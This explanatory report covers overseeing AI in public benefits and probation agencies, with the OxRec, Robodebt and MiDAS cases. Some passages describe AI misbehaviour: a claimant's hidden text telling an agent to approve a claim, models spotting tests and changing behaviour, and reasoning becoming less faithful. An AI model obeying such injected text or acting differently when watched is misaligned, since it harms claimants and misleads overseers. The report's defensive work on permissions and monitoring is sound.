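An agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using other software along the way. It can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong answer leaves the claimant to act on it. Many of the AI tools that governments have described publicly do less than an agent does. Britain's Minute, for example, only transcribes meetings. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, does run agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) cites an incident during the institute's testing as evidence that agents don't always behave as intended.

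AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and a more important task. An agency can limit both before the agent starts. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to process changes in claimants' circumstances. The agent's permissions could look like this.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the file for the current case | Allowed; all other files are closed to it |
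| Draft a letter | Allowed; a caseworker sends it |
| Correct a telephone number | Allowed for up to 50 records a day; the old number stays on file |
| Reduce or stop a payment | A caseworker must approve it |
| Send personal data outside the office | A caseworker must approve it |
| Change a bank account number, delete a record or edit the log | Impossible from the agent's account |

Approval makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, affect someone's money or rights, or send data to outsiders. The office should enforce these rules in the software that holds the records, because the model may not follow an instruction. For example, a claimant could upload a document with hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent might try to do so. The software would block the approval if the agent's account didn't have permission to approve claims.

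A daily limit on how many records an agent can change reduces the damage it can do when nobody is watching. If an agent misreads a form and changes 40 records an hour, it will spoil 480 in a 12-hour night. With a limit of 50 a day, it stops after about an hour and a quarter. The agent also needs its own account. If it uses a caseworker's, it gets all of that person's permissions, and its actions appear in the log under that person's name.

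### Why people can't approve every step

If the agent handles 100,000 cases a year in 40 steps each, it takes four million steps. Approving each one in 30 seconds would take over 33,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time staff, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to understand a step. Most requests would be harmless, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row will soon stop reading them, which makes automation bias likely. If only one step in 100 needs approval, two full-time staff can spend five minutes on each request.

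A reviewer who approves an agent's steps one at a time can also miss a mistake in the overall decision. In the cleaner's case, the agent might open the tax file, copy the figure of €1,620, compare it with the limit and draft a refusal. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Only a reviewer who sees the payslip next to the proposed refusal has a good chance of spotting the back pay, so the request for approval has to show both.

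Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, about 18% of 40-step cases will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.995^40). If a supplier claims 99.5% accuracy, an office should ask whether the figure applies to individual steps or finished cases.

### What an agent's log must show

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes three ways agents make a decision hard to reconstruct. The decision is spread over many steps, so no single record contains it. Evidence ends up in the logs of different systems and companies. Responsibility becomes unclear when one agent passes part of its task to another. The paper lists six kinds of information that a decision record should hold, such as the context, the logic and any human override. Solozobov judges that a system of hand-written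 rules supplies five of the six almost automatically, while an agent fully supplies none.

That score comes from analysis, not from measuring real systems, and an agency can improve on it by design. The benefits office could give every case a single number that all the systems must record, including those of suppliers. Under that number, the log would show:

- who gave the agent the task, and in what words
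- the version of the model and its permissions at the time
- each system it used, what it sent there and what came back
- any part of the task it passed to another agent
- each approval, with the name of the approver and what was on the screen
- the final effect, such as a changed payment or a letter sent.

The office has to store what each system returned, because running the agent again may not produce the same steps. Solozobov also distinguishes repeating a decision from judging it. An auditor may rerun the agent and get the same refusal, but can't tell whether it was right without the payslip and the rule on back pay.

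### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read it for signs of a mistake or an unwanted plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. By December 2026 the warning looked justified. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what a model is doing. Taylor and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

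Models can also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so tests before release provide less assurance on their own. Nobody has shown that a chatbot would answer a question about back pay differently in a test, but the office can guard against this by grading real conversations, which it needs to do anyway.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concluded in May 2026 that existing oversight techniques still largely worked. The experts disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm if its reasoning became unreadable. A benefits office can rely on watching actions more than most organisations can, because it can define in advance which changes to a payment are legitimate. It can keep the agent's written reasoning as a source of leads, but an auditor shouldn't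 accept that reasoning as proof of why the agent refused a claim.

### Using AI to check AI

A second model can read all million conversations, which no team of graders could do. AISI describes using one advanced agent to monitor another as typical. Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, or 20,000 a year, and a checking model catches 80% of these but also flags 3% of the correct answers. It would flag 45,400 answers, of which 16,000 would be wrong. Graders would find about 35 errors in every 100 flagged answers, compared with two in every 100 chosen at random.

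The chatbot and the checker may have learned from much of the same text and may misunderstand the same rule. Suppose half of the chatbot's errors come from counting back pay as regular income, and the checker, which makes the same mistake, catches only 10% of these errors and 80% of the rest. It then misses 9,000 back-pay errors and 2,000 others, or 11,000 in all, compared with 4,000 if its misses were spread evenly. If the office had tested the checker only on other kinds of error, it would still believe that the checker caught 80% of all errors.

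Staff can discover this by grading a random sample of the answers the checker passed. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 11 errors, compared with about four if the checker worked as advertised. A checker from a different supplier may reduce the overlap but can't guarantee independence. Giving the checker information the chatbot didn't have, such as the current text of the rule, helps more, as does using ordinary software where the question allows it. A short program can compare every income limit in the chatbot's answers with the official figure, and a search of a library catalogue can confirm whether a cited book exists.

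Overseers can use AI themselves. Caputo argues that it could let courts, legislators and the public query large official records at much lower cost, and that one evaluation of a system can cover many decisions. An auditor at the benefits office could ask a model to search 10,000 files for signs of back pay, then open the files it finds. Checking a false lead takes a few minutes. The auditor should be more suspicious if the model finds nothing, and should open some of the files it didn't flag before accepting that result.

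## Acting on what oversight finds

Suppose an auditor confirms that the benefits office's recommendation tool counts back pay as regular income, which causes 90 wrong refusals a year. Repairing the software would protect future applicants, but the office also has to find the people it has already wrongly refused.

### Stop, restrict or continue

If the repair takes two months, the tool will handle about 1,670 applications in that time and wrongly refuse 15 people because of back pay. The office could leave it running, add a check or switch it off.

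| Choice for two months | Wrong refusals from back pay | Extra work | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 15 | None | The office knowingly harms applicants |
| Open the payslip before every refusal that concerns income | Close to 0 | About 40 hours | Slightly slower refusals |
| Switch the tool off | Close to 0 | About 560 hours | Delays, and perhaps 33 more errors of other kinds |

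The check takes ten minutes for each of 250 refusals. Without the tool, every application takes 20 minutes longer. The last row is based on an assumed error rate of 7% for staff working alone, compared with 5% for the tool. Restricting the tool is the best choice here because staff can recognise the cases in which it fails. If nobody knew the cause, or if the fault affected everyone, the office would have no safe group of cases to leave to the tool.

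The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew its tool for personal budgets, which people use to arrange their own care, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The value of the lost warnings depends on how many were right. If three-quarters were mistaken, as with the benefits office's flags, the withdrawal also spared many honest people an investigation. An agency that cites the drawbacks of withdrawing a tool should estimate both the correct warnings it would lose and the mistaken investigations it would avoid.

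The Dutch probation service faced a harder choice because every score from its OxRec tool was wrong. In July 2025, the inspectorate warned the service's boards and advised them to repair the tool quickly or suspend it. The service objected that suspension would seriously disrupt its work. It paused the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report came out. At the usual rate of 43,500 uses a year, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months.

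When a member of parliament asked why the service hadn't stopped earlier, the state secretary answered that it had needed time to agree on new ways of working and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible (Struijs and Van Bruggen). The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), describes the replacement. Officers still fill in their structured questionnaire about a person's housing, work, finances and other circumstances, and a colleague may check the advice.

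The same letter calls OxRec a "mirror" that officers used at the end of this process to test their own judgement. If that was all it did, removing it should have been fairly easy. The long preparation suggests that officers depended on it more than the description implies, although changing a compulsory step in thousands of reports would always take some time. The service could also have warned officers and judges about the scores while it prepared the pause, but the letter mentions no such warning.

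### Why appeals leave most errors in place

The right to appeal, which agencies often point to, can leave most of a system's wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose a fault has produced 10,000 wrong decisions and 5% of those affected appeal. Even if all 500 win, 9,500 decisions stay wrong. If half appealed, which would be extraordinary, and all of them won, 5,000 would stay wrong. People who don't know that a decision is wrong have little reason to appeal, and those who are ill, in debt or unable to read the letter may not manage to.

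An office with good logs can look for the errors itself. Suppose it has complete records for 95% of the 10,000 decisions and its search detects the fault in 90% of those.

| Method | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 500 | 9,500 |
| Search of the logs | 8,550 | 1,450 |
| Search, then a letter offering everyone else a review, which 30% accept | 8,985 | 1,015 |

The search will also pick up some decisions that were right. If it finds 3,000 of these, caseworkers will have to check 11,550 files, which takes about 1,900 hours at ten minutes each. The office can reduce this work by paying automatically where the records leave no doubt. It shouldn't cut anyone's payment automatically, because a fault in the search would then harm a new group of people. The logs may also show that some people received too much. The office has to decide, within the law, whether to ask for money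 back from those who gave correct information and had no reason to notice the mistake.

Once caseworkers have confirmed the errors from the payslips, the office should write to the cleaner and the other 89 people, explain the fault, say how much it owes each of them and pay without asking for documents it already has. If the benefit is €300 a month and the cleaner went without it for four months, the arrears are €1,200. That doesn't cover an €80 overdraft charge or a missed rent payment, so the office also needs to explain in the letter how to claim for further losses.

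Some faults make it impractical for people to prove individually that they were affected. A student checked by the Dutch student finance agency could hardly prove that a fair method would have selected someone else. The government's €61 million compensation plan therefore covered more than 10,000 students as a group. This approach also pays some people who had broken the rules, but it doesn't require thousands of others to prove something that only the agency's records could show.

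### Old advice from OxRec

The Dutch government has not offered anything similar to people whom OxRec scored incorrectly. Another officer can read the file with the corrected score and judge whether the advice still makes sense. The state secretary is right that nobody can reconstruct the officers' earlier judgements, but such a review doesn't require that.

The service wouldn't have to review every file in this way. Suppose it recalculates 10,000 scores and finds the wrong category in 2,000 cases. Officers' final judgements match OxRec's category in 78% of cases overall. If the same rate applies to these 2,000, 1,560 reports need attention. Perhaps 200 of those people are still in prison or under supervision, and the service could begin with those whose risk it had overstated. Dutch courts can rarely reopen a final sentence merely because it might have been lighter, but they can still change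 conditions such as supervision or a ban on visiting a certain area.

*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) records another exchange in parliament. Asked whether anyone was known to have received a demonstrably heavier punishment because of an algorithm, the state secretary said no and referred to the earlier letter. That letter says that nobody can establish such effects, so the answer offers little reassurance. In private, the ministry did take the possibility seriously. Its internal note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), later made public, states that probation advice influences decisions on pre-trial detention and sentences.

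People can't find out from the public Algorithm Register whether the fault affected them. Four days after the pause, the Salvation Army's probation branch updated its entry for OxRec. The entry lists the tool as "in development", although officers had used it since 2018, and doesn't mention the faults or the pause. The state secretary promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have announced a review of old cases.

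### Checking that the repair works

A repair can introduce new errors, so the benefits office should run the corrected tool on all 10,000 of last year's applications, not just on the 90 it got wrong. If 115 recommendations change, staff have to explain the 25 that were not among the original 90. For instance, the programmers may have told the tool to subtract overtime as well as back pay, so that it now approves people whose regular income is too high. Somebody other than the programmers should do this check, and the office should check new decisions after a few months.

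According to the ministry's letter, the probation service made its first repair in the autumn of 2025, correcting the swapped formulas while officers were still using the tool. The swap had made the fault with prison terms of under six months harmless, so correcting the swap alone would have let that fault affect scores. Unless the service repaired both at once, a man in the earlier example who had spent three months in prison would have gone from a correct 55.5% to an incorrect 43.9%, and from high risk to medium.

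The letter says the service made several changes but doesn't say whether they included a repair for short prison terms. The service promises a complete check of the software before officers use OxRec again. It has also ordered a data protection assessment and plans to write an evaluation protocol and, for each risk tool, a document accounting for its use. It will examine whether the neighbourhood and income variables discriminate. According to Coenradie and Van Bruggen, it will remove them only if it can't justify the difference they make.

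The ministry wants to resume using OxRec because it expects the tool to make advice more efficient and consistent. During the pause, officers are assessing people without it, so the service could later test that expectation by comparing their judgements with actual reoffending and with what a corrected OxRec would have predicted.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two benefit schemes caused far more damage before anyone stopped them. Both were automated systems that relied largely on fixed rules and simple arithmetic, so the agencies could have found the central mistake by checking the calculations by hand.

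Australia's Robodebt scheme compared what people had told the benefits agency with their annual income from the tax office. When the figures differed and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. Many people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove such debts.

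Michigan launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to handle unemployment benefits. It looked for differences between employers' and claimants' accounts, and it too sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no answer within ten days, it could decide by itself that the claimant had committed fraud, demand the money back and add a penalty of four times that amount.

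| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Government lawyers in 2014; tribunal rulings from 2017; a Senate committee that called for a halt in 2017; a law firm's draft advice in 2018 | Claimants' lawyers; judges who overturned fraud findings on appeal |
| Why it continued | Officials left the legal problem out of their proposal to the cabinet; the department accepted its defeats at the tribunal but didn't apply the reasoning to other debts | Each appeal settled one case; many people missed the deadline because the notice had gone to an online account they no longer used |
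| What ended it | A test case in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General's advice that such debts were unlawful, both in 2019 | A federal lawsuit in April 2015, after which the agency ended fully automatic fraud findings later that year |
| Repayment | A$751 million, which the government had collected from about 381,000 people | About $21 million by 2017, after the agency had wrongly accused around 40,000 people |

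The Australian government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$300 a person. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In Michigan, a further $20 million settlement followed in 2022, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

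Robodebt had many critics, and several identified the right fault, but the department could concede a single case and keep the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero before the judges could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, brought the case that produced a ruling. An agency that wants to learn from appeals therefore needs a rule that every successful appeal leads to a search for similar cases, as the benefits office has for complaints with the same cause.

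Involving staff was not enough to protect claimants. Michigan's agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and overturned 93% of them. It also reviewed more than 31,000 other cases in which staff had some involvement and found no fraud in 44% of them.

### How US agencies met their deadline

The Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI systems or safely stop using them, so agencies had to decide on many systems at once. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies said or published when its reporters asked about the steps they had taken.

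- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact systems in use. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them.
- The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended anything that didn't comply. Its inventory lists one high-impact system.
- NASA also reported that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review.
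- The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them.
- The Environmental Protection Agency was still working on its one high-impact system in use.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

Homeland Security published its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop (2026) found that the department had mostly completed the answers about its high-impact systems, but had also retired some tools and moved others back from full use. Staff may have stopped using these tools, or the department may only have changed their labels. Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so an auditor should check whether as many people still use each tool.

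Each agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, but agencies hardly used them. The only waiver FedScoop describes covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review but also classified the tool as not high-impact, which means it didn't need a waiver. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) examined the plans of four agencies, of which two expected no waivers and two didn't disclose whether they had any.

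The current standard for waivers uses almost the same words as the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, including the "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, though Langevin considers it more permissive. The chief AI officer has to recertify each waiver every year and can't delegate the decision. Reclassifying a system is easier than getting a waiver, because the agency avoids all seven practices at once and doesn't have to renew the decision every year.

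The larger difference is in extensions. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 but could ask for up to another year. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that 206 (91%) of the 227 systems then listed as affecting rights or safety got an extension. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether switching a system off would interrupt critical services. The new memorandum's rules on the deadline don't include extensions, so an agency that needed more time had to stop using the system, obtain a waiver, change its label or miss the deadline. An extension would at least have recorded that the work was unfinished and set a new date.

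### Who is responsible?

Several people contributed to the decision to refuse the cleaner. The caseworker didn't open the payslip. A manager had set a daily target that left little time to open it, and the system owner had approved model 4.2 without testing it on back pay. The supplier may have promised to exclude one-off payments, or the office may never have asked for that. A minister may have cut the number of caseworkers because the tool was supposed to save time.

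Responsibility should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. A caseworker who ignores a clear warning on the screen deserves criticism, but one who follows instructions at the speed the office demands deserves much less. The system owner is responsible for testing, and the manager for the target. If the contract required the tool to exclude back pay, the supplier should pay for the repair and the search for victims. The minister answers to parliament for the whole arrangement, especially for ignoring warnings or approving the scheme without asking whether it was lawful.

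In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The paper draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

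A later case fits the claim well. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, had been watching a video, however, and so was not blameless.

The government cases fit the pattern less well. Robodebt's front-line staff faced angry callers, but the royal commission that reported in 2023 was most critical of senior officials and ministers. One reason the Dutch ministry gave for pausing OxRec was that probation officers shouldn't have to defend using it. When MiDAS made decisions fully automatically, there was no operator to blame. Claimants suffered most from the misplaced blame. The agencies treated them as debtors or fraudsters until they proved otherwise.

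In mass decisions, the human nearest the system is often the person the decision affects. Having officials involved can still protect the system from scrutiny. In the OxRec case, nobody blamed the officers, but the government cited their judgement to explain why it couldn't trace the harm. An agency can prevent this by recording the officer's view before the tool shows its result, so that it can later check whether the score changed anything.

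### What auditors, regulators and courts can impose

Most auditors can publish their findings but can't punish anyone. France is a partial exception. Since 2023 its Court of Accounts has been able to fine officials up to six months' pay for serious breaches of public finance rules that cause significant financial damage. This power would cover few faults in an algorithm, because most of the harm falls on claimants rather than the treasury.

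Data protection authorities in the EU can order an agency to stop processing data, which in practice can stop the tool. They can also fine an agency up to €20 million if their country allows fines on public bodies. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using data in the childcare benefits scandal. The AI Act also lets each country decide how far its own agencies can be fined. A fine comes out of public money, so it may hurt the officials responsible less than an order to stop, which they have to explain to their minister.

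Courts can cancel a decision, forbid the use of a tool or award damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims of MiDAS could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the $20 million settlement followed within months. But courts usually can't act until someone sues, and the test case against Robodebt reached a ruling only after more than three years of automated debt notices.

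Sanctions against individuals tend to come later still. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the civil service's code of conduct 97 times in total. Those still employed faced sanctions including fines and demotion, but the commissioner couldn't demote people who had already left. Ministers face political consequences instead. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later.
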